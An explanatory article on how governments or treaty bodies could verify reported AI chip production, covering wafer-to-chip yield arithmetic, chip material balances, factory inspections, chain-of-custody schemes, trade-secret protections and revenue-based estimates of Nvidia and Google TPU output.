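# Checking reported AI chip production when inspectors have only partial access

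## What a chip production figure counts

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor made to train or run artificial intelligence models. Many companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips for others. The most important foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Governments that want to limit or measure AI computing power can start with the number of chips a company or country has produced, a figure that usually comes from the producer. The verifier is whoever wants to check that figure, such as a national regulator, a treaty body or a rival government. The verifier may see only a few factories and some of the ledgers, far less than the producer sees, and the producer may have a say in which ones.

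Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check each other's compliance with rules on advanced AI. They consider only large-scale use, defined as the computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months, which roughly corresponds to development near the frontier. They prefer counting chips to counting other inputs because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that a verifier could hardly find them. One estimate they cite puts Nvidia's 2023 shipments of the H100 alone at half a million, so a count that missed 1 percent would overlook 5,000 chips, enough for large-scale use if run for a few months. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go beyond tracking chips and let an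 executive council cap total annual production.

The parties have to agree on what an AI chip is before anyone counts chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, about eight times the figure for its H100 model that year. Both figures can be right because the H100 was one of several models. The draft treaty leaves the definition to an annex, partly because inspectors cannot easily tell a chip's function from its appearance. Here "chip" means one finished package, including everything sealed inside it.

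### From wafer to data centre

Production begins when the foundry starts processing a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines build dozens of copies of the same circuit on the wafer. After testing and cutting, each copy is a die. Working dies go on to advanced packaging, which joins one or more processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a separate memory maker. TSMC's main version of this step is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Some dies wait in a die bank, a stock the owner holds for later packaging. The finished package goes through final tests, then to a buyer, who mounts it in a server and eventually switches it on.

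The lags in the table below come from *AI Chip Components*, a dataset in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's chipmaking capacity the largest AI chip designers use. The lags are working assumptions, and Epoch AI gives ranges around them.

| Stage | What one can count | Who holds the record | Time before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Wafers entering the line | Foundry | Fabrication time plus about 10 weeks |
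| Wafer completion | Finished wafers | Foundry, and the designer as its customer | About 10 weeks (8–14) |
| Test and cutting | Working and failed dies | Foundry or test contractor, designer | Between 10 and 8 weeks |
| Packaging | Packages entering the line, HBM stacks used | Packaging plant, memory maker | About 8 weeks (6–10) |
| Final test | Finished chips | Packaging plant, designer | Days to several quarters |
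| Sale and delivery | Chips sold or shipped | Designer, buyer, customs | None |
| Installation | Chips in working servers | Data-centre operator | After the sale, by no fixed interval |

Epoch AI assigns about 77 percent of the wafers and two-thirds of the packaging behind a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. A verifier who compares wafers and sales from the same quarter is therefore mostly comparing different chips. This would hardly matter if output were steady, but Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 to about 66,000 wafers a month during 2025. When output grows that fast, an unadjusted comparison will make chips that are still in production look missing.

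The records are also spread across several companies, in units that are hard to convert into chip counts. TSMC publishes its wafer revenue for each generation of manufacturing process, and Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by assuming a price. Nvidia's accounts separate raw materials, work in process and finished goods, as a verifier would want, but the entries are in dollars at manufacturing cost and cover everything Nvidia sells. To convert the $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026 into a number of chips, Epoch AI has to assume what share belongs to AI chips and then divide by its own estimate of what each chip costs to make. Google and Amazon have their chips built through outside partners, so their unfinished chips do not appear on their balance sheets.

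### What yield does to the count

Someone who knows how many wafers a factory finished can calculate how many chips they should have become:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Die yield is the share of dies that pass their tests, and packaging yield is the share of packages that do. Epoch AI uses these yields and the number of dies per wafer to work back from a known number of chips to the number of wafers used. The number of dies per wafer depends mostly on geometry, so anyone who has measured the die can calculate it. Yield is harder to estimate. Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent for dies made on the most advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end, and 95 to 99 percent for mature packaging. Newer packaging methods start with lower yields and improve over time.

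In a hypothetical example, a factory finishes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 600,000 dies. At a die yield of 70 percent, 420,000 of them work. Each chip needs two working dies, so the packaging plant can attempt 210,000 packages. At a packaging yield of 95 percent, it produces 199,500 chips.

If only die yield changes, the same wafers give 142,500 chips at 50 percent yield and 242,250 at 85 percent, or 1.7 times as many. Packaging yield matters much less here. With die yield back at 70 percent, raising packaging yield from 95 to 99 percent adds only 8,400 chips.

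A verifier can count wafers perfectly and still not know how many chips the factory made. If the true die yield is 70 percent and the producer reports 50, the wafer records match the verifier's count and the reported chips match the reported yield, but 57,000 working chips are recorded as scrap. The verifier cannot easily spot the lie from the reported yield alone, because an honest factory's yield also changes as its engineers fix problems. The verifier would need independent evidence of the yield, such as test results or the failed dies themselves.

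The unit also matters. The 199,500 chips in the example contain 399,000 processor dies, so mistaking a count of dies for a count of chips doubles the total.

### Made, sold, delivered, running

A chip counts as produced once it leaves the packaging plant, but it may be a long time before it counts as sold or installed. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company wrote down $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 finished chips that no customer had received. Epoch AI also relies on a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 of another model, the H200, at the end of 2025. A count of that year's sales leaves out these H200s, though factories had already made them and someone could later use them. That omission may be harmless for a rule about how much a country can compute today, but it is a large gap for a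 rule about how much the country has produced.

Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Sales*, aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running. It does not subtract retired chips, so its cumulative totals are closer to the number ever delivered than to the number now working. Epoch AI thinks the difference is small while sales are growing so fast. That seems reasonable for an estimate of the world's computing power, but less so for an inspector who has to match a list of serial numbers. The database gives 90 percent intervals, which are ranges that the estimator thinks have a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. In most of them, the top is about twice the bottom.

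A production figure can count either chips or computing power. H100-equivalents express the computing power of other chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. To calculate them, Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specification sheets, and performance in practice can differ. H100-equivalents are the better measure of what a stock of chips could do, but seals and serial numbers can only go on physical chips, so audits have to count chips and convert afterwards. The choice of measure also matters for production caps. If a cap limited the number of chips, a producer could switch from H100-class chips to TPUv7-class ones and more than double the computing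 power it produced while staying within the cap.

### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors have a standard method for reconciling such counts, and it carries over to chips fairly well. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula: take the opening inventory, add the increases, subtract the decreases, and compare the result with what is physically there at the end. For chips in one country over one year this becomes:

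unaccounted chips = (opening stock + produced + imported − exported − scrapped) − (installed + stored at year's end)

In an invented example, a country starts the year with 500,000 chips, produces 200,000, imports 50,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 10,000. Its books should show 710,000. Inspectors find 640,000 in data centres and 55,000 in warehouses, which leaves 15,000 unaccounted for. Those chips might have been diverted, recorded incorrectly or still in transit on lorries. The gap equals just under four weeks of production. This calculation works only if every party closes its books on the same day.

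How worrying a gap is depends on what is being counted. The Department of Energy expects a balance of zero for separate items and treats any other result as a problem to investigate. For bulk material, such as powder in a processing plant, it expects some difference because measurements are uncertain. Finished chips are items. Wafers and dies can also be counted individually, but production before the finished chip behaves more like bulk material because the verifier can only estimate the yield, and therefore how many good dies to expect. A balance that starts at final test can therefore be stricter than one that starts at the wafer.

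The opening stock is a weak point in either case, because any error in it carries into every later balance. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring AI training through the chips, Shavit (2023) pointed out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable to locate many of them.

### Correct and complete

A balance can come to exactly zero even if a secret factory is supplying a secret data centre, because it includes neither of them. Inspectors therefore have to check both whether the declared figure is correct and whether anything is undeclared. Baker and colleagues base their framework for AI on the same distinction, applied to the use of chips.

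*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three ways to produce chips in secret. A producer can declare its machines honestly but under-report their output, run undeclared machines inside a declared factory, or build an undeclared factory. Under-reporting affects both questions, because the declared figure is wrong and the missing chips are undeclared. A producer could easily hide this by misreporting yield, as in the earlier example. With an undeclared factory, the declared figure remains correct, and an auditor has no records from that factory to examine.

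The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has dealt with the same distinction for decades. It concluded that inspectors cannot effectively check whether a state's declaration is complete unless the state co-operates closely. This is a problem for anyone designing checks on a reluctant chip producer.

### How much the verifier gets to see

With no access at all, a verifier works from published accounts, trade statistics, satellite images and any intelligence that agencies share. The next level of access is to documents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which firms record every transfer and every period of storage along the supply chain, so that a verifier can compare what the foundry shipped with what the packaging plant received. The verifier can then catch a firm that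 lies alone, but not two firms that agree on a false number.

In managed visits, inspectors enter the factory at sites and times that both sides have agreed on. They can compare the factory's capacity with the claimed production, audit stocks and interview staff. But they see only one day's production, and the host has had time to prepare, so the length of notice matters. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that states that accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' rights, admit them for certain inspections with two hours' notice instead of the earlier 24.

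Continuous monitoring is the highest level of access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who stay in a data centre at all times. A chip factory could also have permanent inspectors, along with cameras and instruments on its machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement, would make monitoring a condition of operating, so production would stop where tracking is not feasible.

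Partial access covers everything between no access and full access, and it can differ from site to site. A verifier might have cameras in one factory and only invoices from the next. Even extensive access to declared sites doesn't establish whether undeclared ones exist. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, where it had the same wider inspection rights, it could conclude this only for declared material.

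## The case for inspecting factories

Inspectors who can enter only a few places have good reason to choose factories, because new AI chips are made in a small number of buildings and then spread widely. Two papers developed this idea in 2023. Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of each owner's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. Such a sample proves little if the owner hides other chips, so the plan also needed a directory of every AI chip and its owner, starting from a reliable count at the factory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker, went into more detail. Its appendix lists the ways a country might secretly obtain AI chips and pairs each with checks, most of them adapted from nuclear arms control. Baker offers this as evidence that a reliable system could exist and states that it is not a policy suggestion.

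Later papers kept the idea of inspecting factories. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Akash Wasil and colleagues include factory inspections among ten methods and look for quick ways to estimate the most a factory could have made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. It is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start monitoring when processor dies and HBM are fabricated. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of rules that factory inspectors could check: a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised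 designs.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford (2026) examine how to verify that nobody has tampered with a chip between its design and the end of manufacturing. They find that no single technique protects well enough, and argue for several overlapping ones, with the strictest checks on chips where an attack would do the most harm. They do not offer a method for counting chips, but a count also depends on chips' integrity, because an inspector who reads serial numbers has to trust that each number belongs to the chip that carries it.

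### Few factories, many hiding places

The number of factories that matter depends on which chips are counted. Shavit reported that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range of manufacturing processes used for efficient AI chips. Scher and Thiergart put the figure for cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. According to the notes to the draft treaty, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run.

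These plants depend on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, lists three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. These machines print the finest circuit patterns on wafers.

With so few sites, a permanent presence looks feasible. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, according to the notes to the draft treaty. Stationing ten at each of two dozen chip factories, to cover every shift, would take 240 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors Shavit reports the IAEA had in 2021.

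Once chips leave the supply chain, they become much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart point out that a lost AI chip has no notable physical attributes and looks like any other computer from a distance. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to house AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million to a company that owns them. It identified the facilities that house only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large, visible sites, so a government with legal powers would do better, but it would still have to search for chips that a factory inspector could have recorded on the day they were made.

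Factories also offer a fallback if monitoring fails, because governments that control them can stop production even if they cannot find every data centre to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider stopping production feasible because there are so few plants and suppliers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has shut down.

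The argument assumes that no secret factory is making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today because they would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They are less confident if a treaty has to control smaller amounts of computing power, since a smaller and cruder plant might then be enough. A more immediate difficulty is a known factory whose government keeps inspectors out. According to the draft treaty's notes, China has an emerging domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips.

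Given all this, it is odd that only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include factory inspections, while seven include a registry of where chips are and six include some tracking of production. A registry depends on its initial entries being accurate, and most of the proposals leave open who would check them on site.

### Counting what a declared factory makes

The simplest way to hide chips is to declare all the machines but understate their output. Baker suggests three checks: putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring what the factory buys, and monitoring what leaves the site.

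An instrument on a lithography machine can log each time a wafer passes through. The log is hard to dispute, but a wafer returns once for every patterned layer, so the inspector has to divide the number of passes by the number of layers to count wafers. If the log shows 400,000 passes and each wafer has 40 layers, the factory has processed 10,000 wafers. If the producer falsely claims that the design needs 50 layers, the same log supports a declaration of only 8,000. With the yields in the earlier example, the 2,000 undeclared wafers would become 39,900 chips. Counters at the start and end of the line avoid this problem because each wafer passes them once, but a producer could still remove wafers in between, so the two kinds of counter work best together.

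Power meters are less intrusive but provide less information. They can show that a factory is running, and a long mismatch between electricity use and declared output would justify questions. However, many things besides output affect electricity use, and a meter cannot distinguish a wafer of AI chips from a wafer of phone processors.

The same processes make AI chips and phone chips, so a factory could report its total number of wafers honestly but label some of the AI wafers as phone wafers. The draft treaty's notes say that inspectors can easily tell the chips apart, partly by the large amount of high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. But that memory is added only at the packaging stage, so an inspector at the foundry has to look at the dies. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips midway through production to check for required security features. The same sample could show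 whether the wafers match their labels, but the inspector would need a reference design for comparison, and the customer who owns the design may object.

Counting wafers also doesn't verify the yield. In the earlier example, a producer with a true die yield of 70 percent reported 50 percent and gained 57,000 chips. Inspectors could catch this by counting and retesting the scrapped dies. A yield of 50 percent should leave 300,000 failures from 600,000 dies, but the real process leaves 180,000. The scrap store will be 120,000 dies short unless the producer has filled the gap with good dies, in which case two in every five dies in the store will pass a retest. Baker proposes that inspectors or unattended cameras watch when a facility destroys old chips. They could also watch the destruction of failed dies, so that the producer can't claim the missing scrap has already been crushed.

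Inspectors can also check output from outside the production line, using suppliers' sales records. A factory cannot process more blank wafers than it has bought or had in stock, so wafer sales set an upper limit on its output. The same reasoning applies to HBM at the packaging plant. If each chip takes six stacks, the 210,000 packages that the plant attempted in the example used 1.26 million. If the memory makers' records show deliveries of 1.44 million, the plant could have attempted 240,000, and it has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, since companies keep spare stock, which inspectors can count. This check is useful because the records belong to someone else, often in another country. It loses most of its value when the supplier and the factory answer to the same government, or when the producer built up a stock before monitoring began.

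For the third check, inspectors stay at the factory's exits and examine what passes through. Arms-control specialists call this perimeter portal continuous monitoring. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed it for thirteen years at designated missile plants. According to the draft treaty's notes, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but they could not enter the plant.

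Chips are a harder case because they are small. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, and one person can lift it. At the yields in the example, those wafers become about 500 chips. Ten carriers therefore hold enough wafers for 5,000 chips, which Baker and colleagues' figures suggest is enough for large-scale use. Weighing lorries would not detect ten carriers. Inspectors would have to route all goods through a few exits, open or scan every container that could hold wafers, and match each one to a declared shipment. These checks catch output missing from the machine logs, whatever the reason it is missing. They miss AI wafers labelled as phone wafers unless someone opens the carrier and looks.

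Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, but this assumes that inspectors can verify a factory's output without stopping production. If they cannot, Baker says the costs could be much higher. This favours instruments and checks at the gates over stocktakes on the factory floor.

### Machines and rooms that nobody declared

Even accurate counters on every declared machine would miss a hidden one, so one of Baker's checks is to compare the building with its plans. Nuclear inspectors call this design information verification. The operator declares what each room is for, and inspectors walk the site to see whether the rooms match the plans and whether any space is unaccounted for. This can expose a hidden production hall, but it is poor at detecting a wrongly described machine in the right kind of room. The results also go out of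 date when the operator alters the building, so inspectors have to repeat the check and watch for construction materials at the gate. Inspection would be easier in a factory designed for it. The IAEA publishes design guidelines for nuclear facilities for this reason, and the draft treaty's notes cite them as a model.

Inspectors also have to search the rooms for undeclared machines, counting what they find and comparing it with the declared list. In Baker's similar search for undeclared chips in data centres, inspectors guard the exits of rooms so that staff cannot carry items into an area already searched. Leading-edge lithography machines are good to count because staff cannot move them during a visit. Smaller equipment, such as testers and dicing saws, is easier to move. Purchase records also help, especially for machines that only one company makes. Spare parts and servicing would leave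 records too.

Once inspectors trust the list of machines, they can calculate the most the factory could have made. Wasil and colleagues suggest a rough version that uses only floor area or the number of lithography machines. This needs little access and would expose a declaration larger than the plant could achieve, but verifiers mostly worry about declarations that are too small. If a factory can process 50,000 wafers a month and declares 30,000, the limit can't show whether it really processed 45,000. Capacity figures are more useful when the factory reports running at full capacity, because the declared machines then have little room for hidden work.

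All these searches work better without warning. Baker recommends short notice, random timing and random samples within each visit, since a small sample can be enough when a large share of the items is illicit. Baker also borrows a rule under which storage sites and data centres would have to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that a site couldn't claim that the chips an inspector wants to see left yesterday. The same rule at a packaging plant would give inspectors a known stock to count whenever they arrived.

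To find undeclared factories, Baker relies on satellites and other intelligence to spot construction, on suppliers' sales records, and on challenge inspections, in which a treaty body can demand to visit a site it suspects.

Baker tentatively considers the full system highly reliable. Anyone trying to keep many AI chips at undeclared locations would have to get past at least five layers of checks. Baker thinks four checks used together could catch such an attempt at least 90 percent of the time: instruments on the machines, all the methods for finding undeclared machines, random checks that declared chips are still in place, and a waiting period before a facility destroys old chips. The 90 percent figure is a judgement based on an analogy with nuclear inspections, and it applies only if inspectors can use all four checks.

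### From foundry to packager to buyer

Even a perfect audit of the foundry does not show how many chips were made. In the running example, 420,000 working dies leave the foundry. Suppose that 360,000 go to the declared packaging plant, which turns them into 171,000 chips, and the other 60,000 go to an undeclared plant, which turns them into 28,500 more. Both the foundry's and the declared plant's records are accurate. An auditor who sees only the foundry cannot tell whether the 60,000 dies were made into chips, stored in a die bank or exported, and one who sees only the declared plant does not know that they exist.

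Shavit proposes a chain of custody to close this gap. The foundry ships its wafers in secure transport, and each company that receives wafers or dies confirms the number. If some go missing, the last holder is responsible. The chain continues through cutting and packaging to the first owner, when the chip's unique number is entered in the directory. Owners must then report resales and losses. In the example, the declared plant signs for 360,000 dies, and the foundry has to account for the rest before it can close its books.

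Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins dies to HBM for frontier AI chips, with no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Shavit worried that the facilities that process finished wafers are less concentrated than the foundries, which is true of the stage as a whole but not of this packaging step. Packaging therefore gives verifiers a second chokepoint, and a useful one because its output is finished chips. A producer who packages dies elsewhere probably gets a lower yield.

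The industry has its own reasons to want such records, mainly to keep out counterfeits. *Silicon Provenance*, from SEMI, the trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, describes an unbroken digital record from raw wafer to final device. The system uses digital signatures to link the design files, the manufacturing data and the finished chip, and it includes independent audits. A treaty body could save much of the expense by building on systems like this. However, a signature shows only who made an entry and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the entry was true. If a clerk records 360,000 dies when 420,000 went out, the signature is still valid, and only a physical count will expose the false number.

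The chain of custody also fails if the foundry and the packaging plant agree on a false number. This is hard to arrange when the foundry, the memory maker and the buyer are in different countries and have different interests, as they often are in TSMC's supply chain, but easy when one government can give orders to all of them. The chain of custody is therefore most convincing for the producers that outsiders can already check most easily. In a closed national supply chain, inspectors would need to count at both ends themselves.

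### Trade secrets

Chipmakers have strong reasons to refuse much of this. Rivals could use a foundry's yield to work out what its chips cost to make. Its recipes, the sequences of steps and machine settings that turn a blank wafer into working dies, took years of expensive trial and error to develop. Its order book shows which products its customers are about to launch, and many of those customers compete with each other. An inspector from a rival country might pass any of this information to a rival company.

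The conflict is hard to avoid, because the verifier needs some of the same information. It needs the yield to convert wafers into chips, the number of layers to convert machine logs into wafers, and customer orders to separate AI wafers from the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten call chip tracking technically sufficient, but their assessment excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so it does not answer the objection. Baker notes that negotiators of nuclear treaties also had to protect commercial secrets and national industries, and that states still accepted inspections. This shows that states can reach an agreement despite concerns about secrecy, but chipmakers might still refuse the particular measurements a chip count needs.

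One reply is managed access, in which inspectors may enter but the host can cover equipment, switch off screens and choose the route. Wasil and colleagues describe this approach for AI training, where inspectors might learn enough to rule out an unauthorised training run without seeing exactly what the developer is working on. In a chip factory, a sealed counter could show inspectors the number of wafer passes but not the machine settings. Managed access protects recipes well and barely affects the wafer count. It hinders the search for hidden machines more, because a sheet that covers a secret process can also cover an undeclared tool. Inspectors could choose a few items for the host to uncover, which would restore some confidence but reveal a few secrets.

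A neutral auditor could see everything and tell the governments only the result. Ilhan and colleagues recommend third-party verification authorities, along with ways to share data privately, to overcome the industry's secrecy about its processes. The auditor would retest the scrap, learn that the true yield was 70 percent, and report only that the declared chip count was wrong. This reply keeps more evidence in use than the others do. But the governments cannot check the auditor's work, and each has to trust that the other has not bribed, threatened or deceived the audit team. Scher and Thiergart suggest a related arrangement for inspecting AI code, in which inspectors live on site and have limited contact with their home country. That would reduce leaks from a factory too, but inspectors would find it harder to consult outside experts when something looked wrong.

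Producers may offer totals instead of details, such as one quarterly figure for all their factories. This hides individual orders and the yield of any one process, but it can also hide cheating. Suppose ten factories make 100,000 chips each, and inspectors tolerate an error of 3 percent. If one factory conceals 20,000 chips, its own figure is off by 20 percent, but the combined total is off by only 2 percent, which is within the tolerance. Even if the total were off by more than 3 percent, the inspectors would not know which factory to visit.

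Cryptography lets a factory commit to its records before showing them to anyone. Each evening the factory computes a hash of its records, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the inspectors. Months later the inspectors pick a few days at random, read those records in full and check that they match the hashes. The factory reveals only those days, and it cannot rewrite any records undetected after it learns which ones the inspectors want. Shavit uses hashes in the same way to protect records of AI training. A more ambitious system could take encrypted figures from the foundry and the packaging plant and reveal only the difference between them, so inspectors would learn that 60,000 dies were missing without seeing either company's total. Like a signed record, both methods stop a producer from changing its records later, but those records may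 have been false from the start, so inspectors still need a counter, a gate or a physical stocktake to compare them with.

Negotiators could give up some of these details with less harm to verification than others. A verifier who lacks yield data but can still count finished chips at the packaging plant knows how many chips the plant made, and is unsure only about dies that may have disappeared earlier. Without access to the packaging plant, a verifier who knows the yield can still estimate how many chips the dies should have become. With neither, the verifier has little more than a wafer count. The table shows the effect of losing each kind of access while keeping the others, using the running example of 10,000 wafers.

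| Access lost | What inspectors can still check | What they can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Machine data | Wafers bought, goods leaving through the gates, scrap, finished chips, and the most that the listed machines could make | How many wafers the line really processed. They will notice under-reporting only if purchases, scrap or shipments fail to match |
| Yield data, including scrap tests | Wafers processed, shipments, and finished chips at the declared packaging plant | How many working dies the wafers gave. Any total from 142,500 to 242,250 chips fits the wafer count, so good dies can leave as scrap |
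| The packaging site | Wafers, working dies sent out, and HBM deliveries that suppliers report | How many chips exist. The 420,000 dies allow at most 210,000, but some may be in a die bank or at another plant |
| Surprise visits | Permanent counters, cameras and gates, suppliers' records, and large fixed machines | Whether the site looks the same on other days. Staff have time to move small equipment and stock, or to prepare false records |

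## The case for estimating output from outside

A verifier who cannot enter any factory can still read company accounts. Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers are publicly traded, so they have to publish their earnings. A verifier can estimate how many chips a designer sold from the total buyers spent on them and the approximate price of each. The industry's supply of memory and packaging can also be used to estimate how many chips it could have made. Epoch AI has built public models of both kinds. They were meant for studying AI progress rather than enforcing a treaty, but they show how well a verifier could check a declaration without visiting a factory.

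Estimates based on financial accounts have some advantages over inspections. They need nobody's permission, reveal no manufacturing recipes and can go back several years. They may also pick up chips from an undeclared factory, because buyers still paid for those chips and somebody still supplied the memory inside them.

### From revenue to chips

The revenue method comes down to one calculation:

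chips of one model = chip revenue × that model's share ÷ average price

Epoch AI starts by isolating Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre division earned $115.3 billion. The Compute category accounted for $102.3 billion of this, and networking equipment for the rest. Compute includes some software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99 percent of it as hardware.

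The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial ones. They put sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, at $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates prices from press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. It estimates that the H100 and the similar H200 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each in 2024. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue corresponds to between 312,500 and 400,000 chips.

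None of these inputs is exact, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from the range for each input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

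### Google's TPUs in 2024

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not publish how many it has. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI therefore starts its estimate with Broadcom's sales.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year, including networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70 percent of its AI chip revenue, which gives $7.9 to $8.5 billion. Besides Google, the main customer for these accelerators was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta disclosed this only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google, or slightly more if Meta also bought other products from Broadcom.

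TPUs had no market price in 2024, because Google was the only direct buyer. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU model cost to make and then adds Broadcom's profit. The example below applies these steps to an invented chip. The wafer and packaging prices are Epoch AI's middle estimates for common processes, the memory price is in the middle of its range, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
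|---|---|---|
| Processor die | $17,500 wafer ÷ (60 dies × 70% yield) | $417 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes × $15 | $1,200 |
| Packaging | $12,000 wafer ÷ 30 packages | $400 |
| Losses in packaging | $2,017 ÷ 95% yield, less $2,017 | $106 |
| Board, power parts, assembly and tests | Assumed | $300 |
| Cost to make | Sum of the above | $2,423 |
| Price at a 60% margin | $2,423 ÷ (1 − 0.60) | About $6,060 |

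Memory accounts for half the cost here, so an error in its assumed price matters more than an error in the wafer price. Memory is also a large share of the cost of real chips. Epoch AI estimates that, across the AI chips it tracks, memory rose from 52 percent of component spending in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

The margin is profit as a share of the selling price, so a 60 percent margin makes the price two and a half times the cost. Broadcom does not publish its margin on TPUs. Epoch AI uses a range of 50 to 65 percent, based on executives' comments and the bank UBS's estimate of 55 percent. Going from 50 to 65 percent raises the price by 43 percent and cuts the estimated number of chips by 30 percent.

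Google bought three TPU models in 2024. The table combines Epoch AI's costs and prices with the sum of its quarterly estimates for that year.

| Model | Cost to make | Median price to Google | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 1.45 million |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.52 million |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.21 million |

With this mix, the average price is about $3,600, so $7.25 billion buys about 2 million TPUs. The quarterly estimates add up to 2.19 million. This is higher mostly because they cover the calendar year, which ended about two months after Broadcom's financial year, and Broadcom's sales were growing.

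The revenue is the firmest part of this calculation. Assuming that accelerators made up 70 percent of Broadcom's AI sales instead of 65 percent changes the estimate of Google's spending by only about 7 percent. The mix of chip models matters far more. The same $7.25 billion would buy 2.7 million chips if all of them were v5e and 1.2 million if all were v5p. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the mix relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. Its price estimates have better support, since a semiconductor research firm separately estimated about $3,000, $6,000 and $4,000 for the three models.

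In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its mix and margins after feedback from experts. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by about 5 percent, but its estimate of their combined computing power rose by 36 percent, mainly because it now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner. The revision would have made little difference to a verifier checking a limit on the number of chips, but it might have changed the verdict on a limit on computing power.

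### How far off the estimates could be

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle estimate. For an estimate of 2 million TPUs, the range would be about 1.3 to 3 million. If Google had made 2 million and declared 1 million, the declaration would look wrong because it falls below that range. If it had declared 1.8 million, nobody could tell from this estimate alone that the figure was too low. The method is a cheap way to catch a large understatement, but it cannot replace an inspector's count when the missing share is small.

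Epoch AI's intervals are narrower for companies that publish more. For Nvidia's H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, the bounds are within a factor of 1.2 of the estimate. For Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter, Epoch AI estimates 358,000 chips, with an interval of 216,000 to 535,000. It has no revenue model for Huawei. It instead combines other analysts' estimates and warns readers not to take the resulting intervals too literally.

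### Ceilings on supply

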